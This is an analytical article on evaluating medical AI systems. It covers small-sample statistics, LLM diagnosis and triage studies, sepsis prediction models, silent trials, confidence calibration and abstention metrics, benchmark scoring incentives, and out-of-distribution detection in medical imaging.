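A tester needs far fewer cases to show that a system is bad than to show that it is safe. If the system gets eight of ten cases wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at least 49%. A small test is therefore worth running, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof of safety.

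These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but published studies often inflate the count by using the same case repeatedly. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery* reports 162 gradings without one dangerous answer and calls this "a meaningful safety floor". But those gradings came from nine graders who assessed six LLMs on the same three cases. For any one model, three cases without a dangerous answer are compatible with a dangerous-answer rate of up to 63%. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* ranked four LLMs on ten vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), also too few to establish that the best one is safe.

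### Rare diseases in hospital notes

About one American in ten has a rare disease, so a hospital can build a reasonably large test group by pooling many such diseases. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MIMIC-RD*, using MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of hospital records. They sampled 1,000 patients, and software found 223 whose notes mentioned a rare disease. Four medical students then checked the mentions, and a diagnosis counted only if at least three agreed. That left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses of 120 different diseases.

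Each LLM received a list of the patient's symptoms and findings, 128 on average, and had to rank the ten most likely rare diseases. The best of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, put the right disease first for 20% of the diagnoses and in its top ten for 40%. Counted by patient, the top-ten figure was 35%, but with only 145 patients, the true figure could be from about 27% to 43%. OpenBioLLM, a version of the older Llama 3 with extra training on biomedical text, had the right disease in its top ten for only 26% of the diagnoses, so a medical model does not necessarily recognise more diseases.

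The models tended to succeed when a patient closely matched the description in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, and to fail when the match was looser. Doctors presumably find atypical patients harder to diagnose too, but no doctors took the test.

The test was unusually hard in that the models had to pick out the relevant findings from a long list that probably contained many unrelated ones. But the models were asked for rare diseases, which made the task easier by ruling out the common conditions that would normally compete with them. It also helped that the findings came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. All five models were openly available, so the 40% is not an estimate for the strongest commercial systems.

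LLMs have done better in other studies. Eiz AlDin and colleagues report top-ten results about 35% below those of Chen and colleagues, who identified rare diseases from the standard codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. More than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct match in those codes, so the coded diseases may be the better-known ones. Other studies used edited case reports, which leave out most of the irrelevant detail in a real record. Even in MIMIC-RD, the best model's 20% is far better than chance, since a single finding can fit more than 1,000 rare diseases. An LLM can therefore help by suggesting a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, but a disease's absence from the list is poor evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

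### What counted as an 80% failure

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed each case in stages. Early on, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far. Later they had to choose tests, give a final diagnosis and plan treatment. Business Standard reported that AI chatbots had misdiagnosed more than 80% of early clinical cases, but the study's figure is not a misdiagnosis rate.

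Medical students compared each response with a set of answer options. A response passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model therefore failed if it named four of five correct diseases, or if it named all five and added an incorrect one, even if it listed the patient's actual disease first.

Under this rule, a model that produces fairly good lists can still have a very high failure rate. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the model fails about 80% of such questions. The article's other results suggest something similar happened. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and accuracy was only about 8 percentage points lower on differential questions than on questions about tests. These accuracy figures are hard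 to reconcile with the failure rates unless they include partial credit.

Differences in counting may also explain why reports of the final diagnoses vary. HealthDay (2026) reported a failure rate below 40%, while *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mass General Brigham, reported that more than 90% of final diagnoses were correct. The press release also reported that every model failed more than 80% of the time on differential diagnosis, whereas the article itself uses the word "often".

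The models clearly did better with all the facts, but part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a list allows more mistakes than a single diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because a model also fails if it lists too many diseases.

The vignettes are public teaching cases, so the models may have seen them in training. The study therefore mainly tests models on familiar diseases with facts missing, and the 80% is not an error rate for OOD cases. The study also doesn't measure the best LLMs can do, because Rao and colleagues switched off web search and optional reasoning settings. The newest models they tested included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The study did not compare the models with doctors, so we don't know how many doctors would pass under the same rule.

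### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its January launch. They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

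For emergencies, the chatbot chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%). These answers came from four vignettes about two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), the chatbot made no such error in 128 answers. But success on only four conditions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% across conditions of that kind. Neither result supports a precise error rate for emergencies in general.

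The chatbot's explanations are more informative than the percentage. In one asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It had recognised the disease but underestimated how it would progress. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency. This is plausible, but they had no access to the data to check. The chatbot also did badly with non-urgent patients, recommending more care than necessary in 65% of answers about them, although it sent none of them to the emergency department.

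OpenAI rejected the study's conclusion. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. The test prompt did forbid clarifying questions and require a single choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this kept the chatbot from giving more qualified advice, but argue that it is unlikely to do better with real users, who provide less complete information.

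In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignettes to six other models to test the effect of the format. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. The rate rose to 50% when the vignettes were in a patient's words and the models could answer freely. It was 21% when the vignettes were still in a patient's words but the models had to choose one letter.

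Free answers did not score better than multiple-choice answers, which suggests that the multiple-choice format was not simply hiding good advice. But every free answer counted as an error recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and many told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The judges, themselves LLMs, had to turn each conditional plan into one letter. The researchers' earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette had the opposite result. Three models chose the emergency level in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in every run when they could answer freely.

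The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether same-day care with a warning is good enough for the asthma patient. Three physicians in the original study independently assigned the urgency levels, with high agreement, but the physician who audited the replication did not think this patient had to go straight to the emergency department. A system's score on such a case depends partly on which doctor set the standard. The replication also does not show that ChatGPT Health triages patients safely, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to it.

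Vignettes are useful for isolating the effect of one detail. In another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a man reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results made him no safer. A hospital would be unlikely to discover this effect from ordinary records, because no two patients differ in only one respect.

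### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Hospitals that tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from 2018, got very different results, and a widely discussed 2021 evaluation was among the poor ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. Sepsis is not rare and the hospitals all used the same software, so neither an unusual diagnosis nor a different product explains the spread. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

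Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The new version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86%, so this time the outside results were broadly in line with the company's.

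Training the system on a site's own data did not remove the need to test it there. To catch 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alarm went on to develop sepsis, so there were about three to seven false alarms for every correct one.

The evaluation also left out some of the most urgent cases. At Epic's recommendation, it excluded scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count was not yet available, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The reported accuracy does not apply to patients who are already septic when they arrive.

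### Silent trials on live cases

Whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the diagnosis by choosing which facts to include. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the triage vignettes gave exact durations and organised histories that few patients would produce. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that in another study, an LLM's accuracy dropped dramatically when real people supplied the information instead.

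Real patient records are more realistic than vignettes, but a small sample of either gives imprecise estimates. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* tested chatbots on 37 emergency-department patients. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe triage advice for eight of them (22%), but the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 38%.

In a silent trial, the system receives live cases as they arrive, and its answers are stored but hidden from doctors and patients. Reviewers should settle each final diagnosis before they see the system's answer, so that it cannot influence them, and then compare the two. The system has to work with whatever is in the record at that moment, even when laboratory results are late or notes are badly worded. The trial also shows how often OOD cases occur. The invented hospital's 50 a month is an assumption, and a real hospital would have to count its own.

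Vignettes also leave out timing. A sepsis alarm has little value if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Among patients whom the second version of Epic's sepsis model flagged correctly, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, depending on the site.

Reviewers in a silent trial may have to wait months for the correct diagnosis, especially with rare diseases. If they close a case when the patient goes home, they may mark the system correct for agreeing with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. A three-month trial at the invented hospital would collect 150 OOD cases, which is enough to reveal very low accuracy on them but probably too few to judge each disease or scanner separately.

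Hospitals can also use a silent trial to compare two versions of a system on the same patients. At the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study, the first Epic model kept running silently after the second had taken over the alarms. The second model's alarms complicate its results, because an alarm can prompt a doctor to take blood cultures and start antibiotics, which are both part of the study's definition of sepsis. The model could therefore have helped create cases that it then appeared to predict. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so the effect was probably not large, but a silent trial before launch would have avoided the problem.

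## Measuring confidence and the willingness to abstain

A hospital can use confidence scores to withhold doubtful answers, but only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 test cases and reports one of three levels of confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
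| 55% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

### Calibration error, confident errors and the error curve

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap in each band, and gives bands with more answers more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. The gaps in the table are 5, 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points.

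A low ECE does not mean that the scores are useful. This system is right on 70 of the 100 cases, so if it reported 70% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, yet nobody could use the scores to tell which 30 answers were wrong. ECE can also hide poor results in a small group of cases. The invented hospital in the previous section asks 950 questions about familiar cases, with 90% accuracy, and 50 about OOD cases, with 20% accuracy. If the system reports 90% confidence for all of them, the ECE is only 3.5 points, although the gap between confidence and accuracy on the OOD cases is 70 points.

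The rate of confident errors is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong with confidence above a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the system in the table makes four confident errors in 100 cases, a rate of 4%. A doctor looking at an answer marked 95% instead needs to know what share of such answers are wrong, which is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The rate of confident errors also depends heavily on the threshold. A system that never reports confidence above 79% makes no confident errors at a threshold of 80%, however often it is wrong.

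A risk–coverage curve plots error rate against answer rate and shows what a hospital gains by withholding answers. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, withholds the least confident first, and recalculates the error rate after each step. In the example, the error rate is 30% if the system answers everything, 25% if it withholds the answers with 55% confidence, and 10% if it gives only those with 95% confidence, which leaves 60 cases for a doctor. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so a system whose scores are all too high can still have a good one. If the scores are uninformative, the curve is flat.

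### When an answer is worth giving

To choose a point on the curve, the hospital has to decide how bad an error is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c points on average. This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

When the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the system should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 90% when the penalty is 9 times the reward (c = 9), and to 99% when it is 99 times the reward (c = 99).

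The value of c is a medical judgement. Setting it at 9 means that one wrong diagnosis does as much harm as nine right ones do good, compared with leaving the case to a doctor. The same system may need different values for different conditions. Wrongly ruling out a bleed in the brain is more serious than wrongly ruling out a broken toe, so ruling out a bleed should require a higher probability.

Abstaining also takes up a doctor's time and makes the patient wait. If an abstention loses a points, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and a = 1, it is 80% instead of 90%. A clinic with no doctor on duty at night might therefore reasonably use a lower threshold than a teaching hospital, as long as it doesn't understate the harm of errors.

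The rule refers to the real chance of being right, which may differ from the score on the screen. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the table shows what happens if a hospital takes the scores at face value. It accepts the answers scored 95% and those scored 75%, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and earns 60 − 3 × 20 = 0 points. If it accepts only the answers scored 95%, it earns 36 − 3 × 4 = 24 points. The 80 answers in the first policy reach 75% accuracy on average only because the answers scored 95% make up for those scored 75%, which are right just 60% of the time. With c = 9, even the answers scored 95% earn 0 points overall, the same as not using the system.

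### Removing the right answer

How readily a model abstains is harder to measure, because the tester needs cases in which abstaining is the right response. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) created such cases from 500 four-option questions in MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing that option as abstaining and any other choice as an error. They classed an error as confident if the model's stated confidence was above 80%.

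| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Confident errors | Average confidence with the right answer listed | Average confidence with it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 62% | 43% | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 63% | 42% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% | 19% | 81% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 76% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 80% | 83% | 91% | 97% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because it lowered its confidence much more when the right answer was missing. GPT-4o is safer if users see only the chosen answer, since it was wrong less often. GPT-5 is safer if the software withholds every answer at or below 80% confidence, since errors would then reach the user in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. But that threshold would probably also withhold many of GPT-5's correct answers, because its average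 confidence was only 81% even on the original questions.

ECE reverses the ranking of the two models, at 60 points for GPT-5 and 49 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's ECE exceeds the 50-point difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is possible only if its accuracy was higher than its stated confidence in some confidence bands. Abstentions with low stated confidence could explain this. When a model answers "insufficient information" with 20% confidence, the 20% may refer to its confidence in a diagnosis, but ECE counts it as low confidence in a correct answer.

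The type of confidence score also matters. LLaMA-3's average stated confidence was 97%, but the average token probability of the option it chose was 28%, barely above the 25% that each option would get if the model had no preference. Token probability might have been a better warning. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report token probability only for the questions with the right answer removed, so it is unclear whether it would have been higher with that answer available.

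Some of the published figures cannot be right. LLaMA-3's abstentions and errors should add up to 100% but add up to 95%, and it has more confident errors than total errors. Several of the ECE values for the original questions are also too low, because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. For GPT-4o, that difference is 12.5 points, but the reported ECE is 11.9. The abstention and error rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are consistent with each other, so the main comparison still holds. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the other models are older, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

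### Was the information really insufficient?

The wording of the replacement option is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. "The information is insufficient" is false, because only the list of options changed and the question still contained everything needed to work out the correct answer. Suppose a question describes a clot in the lung, and "pulmonary embolism" is no longer among the options. A model that recognises the clot has to choose between three wrong diagnoses and this false statement, whereas "none of the above" would have been true. Some of the errors may therefore come from models that knew the diagnosis and picked the closest option left.

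The experiment also did not penalize models for abstaining too often. The right answer was missing from all 500 modified questions, so a model that always chose "insufficient information" would have scored 100%. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) uses a better design, with 154 questions that cannot be answered from the reports and 460 that can. It counts how many unanswerable questions a model answers and how many answerable ones it declines, so a model that declines every question gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

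*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models when the information they needed was missing. They had to classify a mammogram after receiving a blank image, no image or an unrelated photo, and they could choose "none of the above". When asked how suspicious the mammogram looked, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma never did. The tendency to answer without evidence therefore isn't just a product of awkward wording, and it varies a great deal between models. The meaning of their confidence also varies. Qwen abstained with nearly 100% confidence, while InternVL's confidence was close to zero when it abstained because there was no image.

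In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct answers and added warnings to the questions. The mildest warning was that some details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously. Accuracy hardly changed, and average confidence fell by at most about 4 points. The researchers conclude that models fail to take account of signs of uncertainty.

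But the warnings did not remove or change any clinical facts, and accuracy stayed the same, so there was little reason for a well-calibrated model to become less confident. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, and a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse. GPT-4o was overconfident with or without the warnings.

The warnings also had more effect than the averages suggest. Confident errors fell from 18% with the plain question to 13% with the strongest warning for GPT-4o, and from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell by only 4 points, but about a third of its confident errors apparently dropped below the 80% threshold. A hospital that applies a threshold might find such a warning useful, although it would have to check how many correct answers also dropped below the threshold.

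### When confidence follows the evidence

Testing whether a model responds to weaker evidence requires varying the evidence, as Nazzal did in the experiment with Alzheimer-type decline and depression. The results are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 nano's confidence followed the strength of the evidence, and leaving out informative facts, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results, lowered it by about 5 points. In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 88%.

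Conflicting evidence had almost no effect on the model's confidence, perhaps partly because the model has to compare findings to detect a conflict, whereas a missing test is easy to notice. Five of its seven errors came from the conflicting Alzheimer-type cases described earlier, and the other two came from similar cases with missing facts.

Seven errors are too few for a precise AUROC, and the model only had to choose between two well-known conditions. The study therefore shows that an LLM's confidence can be informative when the diseases are familiar, but not that its confidence would be lower for a disease that barely appeared in its training data.

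Across all trials with a correct answer, GPT-4.1 nano was underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an ECE of 15 points. LLaMA-3 had almost the same ECE on the exam questions with warnings, but it was overconfident, at about 75% accurate and 90% confident. ECE cannot distinguish underconfidence, which sends too many cases to doctors, from overconfidence, which lets errors through.

Newer models did not always have more informative confidence scores. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 92%, but GPT-5 nano reached only 64%, well below the older GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 answered all 108 trials correctly, so there was no way to test whether its confidence was lower on wrong answers, but its average confidence was only 79%. A hospital that required a stated confidence of 90% would probably have withheld many of its correct answers.

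### Radiology's Last Exam

A larger benchmark has begun to include abstention in its main score. Its first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measured only accuracy. It used 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image. Four specialist radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per case and received half a point if it was partly correct. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%.

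The prompt required the models to give only the diagnosis, without any statement of uncertainty. A model that could not identify the diagnosis had to guess, as on the benchmarks that reward guessing, so the results cannot show whether it would have abstained if allowed.

In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The progress since GPT-5 is clear, but the comparison with trainees is less certain. The original study also lists trainees' accuracy as 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays, and these figures cannot average 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%, which would put Gemini somewhere between slightly below the trainees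 and level with them.

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. Participants rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if right and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

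These scores depend on confidence and abstention as well as accuracy, so they are not accuracy rates. The radiologists' 988.7 points are about 49% of the maximum. They could have reached that by answering half the cases correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering every case with full confidence and getting about 75% right, because a wrong answer at full confidence loses as many points as a correct one earns. The scores also cannot be compared with the 83% from the first version, which used different cases and scoring.

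Claude Fable 5 led on the confidence-weighted score, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, nearly level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a third index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist. A hospital that chose the most accurate model would therefore not have got the one best at handing over cases. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

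The radiologists are a useful comparison but not a standard of good calibration, because experts can also fail to notice when a case is beyond them. Guetta (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), reports on an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but remained very confident.

### A score that rewards exaggeration

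The scoring in RadLE 2.0 discourages wild guesses, but it may also reward overconfidence. Suppose a right answer earns s points and a wrong one loses s points, with a larger s at higher confidence levels. A participant with probability p of being right then scores ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1) on average. If p is above 50%, this grows with s, so the participant should always claim full confidence rather than an intermediate level. If p is below 50%, every level loses points on average, so the participant should abstain.

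For example, suppose a model gains or loses 10 points on an answer given with full confidence and 5 on one given with medium confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 2 points if it claims full confidence, but only 1 if it reports the more honest medium level. Even if models aren't told the scoring rule, one that habitually overstates its confidence will rank above an equally accurate but more honest one, as long as it is right on more than half the cases it answers.

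The rule also implies that a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer earns. In a hospital where c = 9, a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9). A high RadLE score therefore does not show that a model abstains often enough for such a hospital. The Decoder describes equal gains and losses only for answers given with high confidence, so this criticism depends on whether scoring works the same way at lower confidence levels.

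The Brier score, a long-established measure, removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of being right is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the confidence the system reports, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so honest reporting is the best strategy. At p = 60%, reporting 60% gives an average score of 0.24, while claiming 100% gives a worse score of 0.40.

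The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so a single value can be hard to interpret. In Nazzal's experiment, GPT-5.5 made no errors and scored 0.063, only slightly better than GPT-4.1 nano, which made seven errors and scored 0.077. The scores were close because the Brier score penalized GPT-5.5 for being too cautious.

A benchmark can keep simple confidence levels and still encourage honesty if the penalty rises faster than the reward as confidence increases. Suppose a low-confidence answer gains 6 points if right and loses 6 if wrong, while a high-confidence answer gains 10 or loses 20. High confidence then has the better expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 78%. A Brier score can also allow for abstention. *RadRef* (2026), a method for grading AI-written X-ray reports, scores each finding that the report asserts or denies and gives zero for a finding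 it leaves out. But it compares the report with another model's reading of the X-ray, so a correct report can lose points if that model is wrong.

### Setting a hospital's threshold

A hospital should first work out the accuracy it needs from the harm of an error and the harm of an abstention. It can then use the confidence scores from a silent trial to choose a threshold. The hospital sorts the answers into bands by score and finds the lowest score above which every band is accurate enough. Checking only the average accuracy above the threshold is not sufficient, as the example with c = 3 showed.

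Each band needs enough cases to establish its accuracy. If the requirement is 90%, the hospital needs 29 cases in a band, all answered correctly, to be 95% confident that the band's accuracy is above that level. With one error, it needs 46 cases. The hospital should then test the threshold on a fresh set of patients, because the value that looked best on the first set probably did so partly by chance.

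Some methods choose the threshold automatically. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) selects which outputs to accept while keeping the risk of error at a chosen level, and tests this on AI-written chest X-ray reports. One signal it uses is the number of different meanings among several reports the model writes for the same X-ray. Conformal methods base their guarantee on cases with known outcomes, and it normally holds only if new patients resemble those cases.

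A confidence threshold applies only to one version of a model and one way of prompting it. In Nazzal's experiment, replacing the lettered options with named ones lowered GPT-4.1 nano's confidence by about 3 points, enough to move answers across a threshold. The hospital should check the bands again after a software update or a change to the prompt.

The hospital also needs to look at the answer rate. With the scores in the opening table, a threshold of 95% would leave doctors with 600 of every 1,000 cases. If they don't have time for that many, lowering the threshold would give them fewer cases but lead to more errors. The hospital might do better to limit the system to a type of case for which its scores are more informative.

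A carefully chosen threshold can still miss the OOD cases. Suppose the invented hospital's threshold withholds answers on 350 of the 950 familiar cases and raises accuracy on the other 600 to 96%, which leaves 24 errors. If all 50 OOD cases keep high scores, the system still answers them and gets 40 wrong. Accuracy across the 650 answers is 90%, so the hospital appears to have met its target, but the OOD cases now cause 63% of the errors, up from 30% without a threshold. Raising the threshold further would mostly withhold answers on more of the familiar cases.

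## Recognising unfamiliar cases at the time of use

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a separate check that runs before the system shows its answer. It scores how unusual the case is, and if the score is above a threshold, the software flags the case and withholds the answer. A lower threshold catches more OOD cases but also flags more familiar ones. Studies therefore often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar cases, and report how many OOD cases it misses. They also report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random OOD case a higher score than a random familiar one.

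### Checks on the image

The simplest detectors examine only the input. Software can read the body part and type of scan from the image file, measure sharpness and contrast, and reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier. This software needs no access to the classifier, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Cao and colleagues that lists three kinds of image to reject: badly prepared images, unrelated images such as cat pictures, and images showing a condition or artefact absent from the training data. Input checks are suited to catching the first two, but a sharp, correctly positioned chest X-ray of a lung disease the model was not trained on will usually pass.

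### The classifier's own scores

The most common detector of unseen diseases flags a case when the classifier's highest percentage, its maximum softmax probability, is low. It needs only the percentages and relies on the highest one being lower for unfamiliar cases.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a low percentage shows uncertainty about which label on the list is right, not about whether any of them is. If a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, the model might split the percentages between them and trigger a flag, although both diseases are familiar. If a patient has an unseen disease that resembles pneumonia, the model may give pneumonia 94% and trigger no flag.

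Li and colleagues found that everyday photographs of familiar kinds were hard to tell from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones when they had several possible labels, with an AUROC of only about 60%. In tests of 14 models, detectors based on the classifier's scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Some of these detectors use the highest raw score instead, which can reveal a patient who fits none of the listed diseases well. But raw scores can also grow as cases get further from the training data, as Hein and colleagues proved.

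### Distance from the training examples

Just before it computes its scores, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector records the features of all the training images and calculates their average and spread for each disease. It then measures how far a new image is from the nearest average. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

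d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new image's features, μ is their average for one disease, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 6, it is only 1 away, which is not unusual.

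The detector needs the network's internal features and statistics from the training images, so normally only the developer can build it. It also fails if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes the new disease. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the distance detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

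Even when useful features exist, the detector has to find them among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to choose the best features, which raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one collection of OOD images made detection worse on others, so a hospital cannot choose the right features in advance if it does not know which unfamiliar disease will appear next.

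### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and flag the cases on which they disagree. If one network gives disease A 90% and disease B 10%, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each disease. Two networks that both give each disease 50% produce the same average, but their predictions match and indicate that the case is ambiguous.

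Software can separate disagreement from shared uncertainty using entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both examples. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits in the first example and 1 bit in the second. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement in the first example and none in the second.

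Several networks take more computing power to train and run than one, and they can all learn the same shortcut. Li and colleagues add that the networks' predictions agree more as the developer collects more familiar cases. Disagreement about an unseen disease therefore shrinks, even though the training data still contains no examples of it.

### Training on some rare diseases to recognise others

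*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to train a detector directly on rare diseases, using 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common skin conditions each had at least 100 cases. Another 199 conditions were rarer, some with a single case, but in the wider collection such conditions together made up about 20% of patients.

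The researchers, from Google, divided the 199 rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so no rare condition in the test had appeared in training. They gave each rare training condition its own label and also trained the network to distinguish common conditions from rare ones. This worked better than other methods that used rare cases in training, including one that gave them all a single "other" label. The test may have been harder than clinical practice, because some real patients would have rare conditions that the network had already seen.

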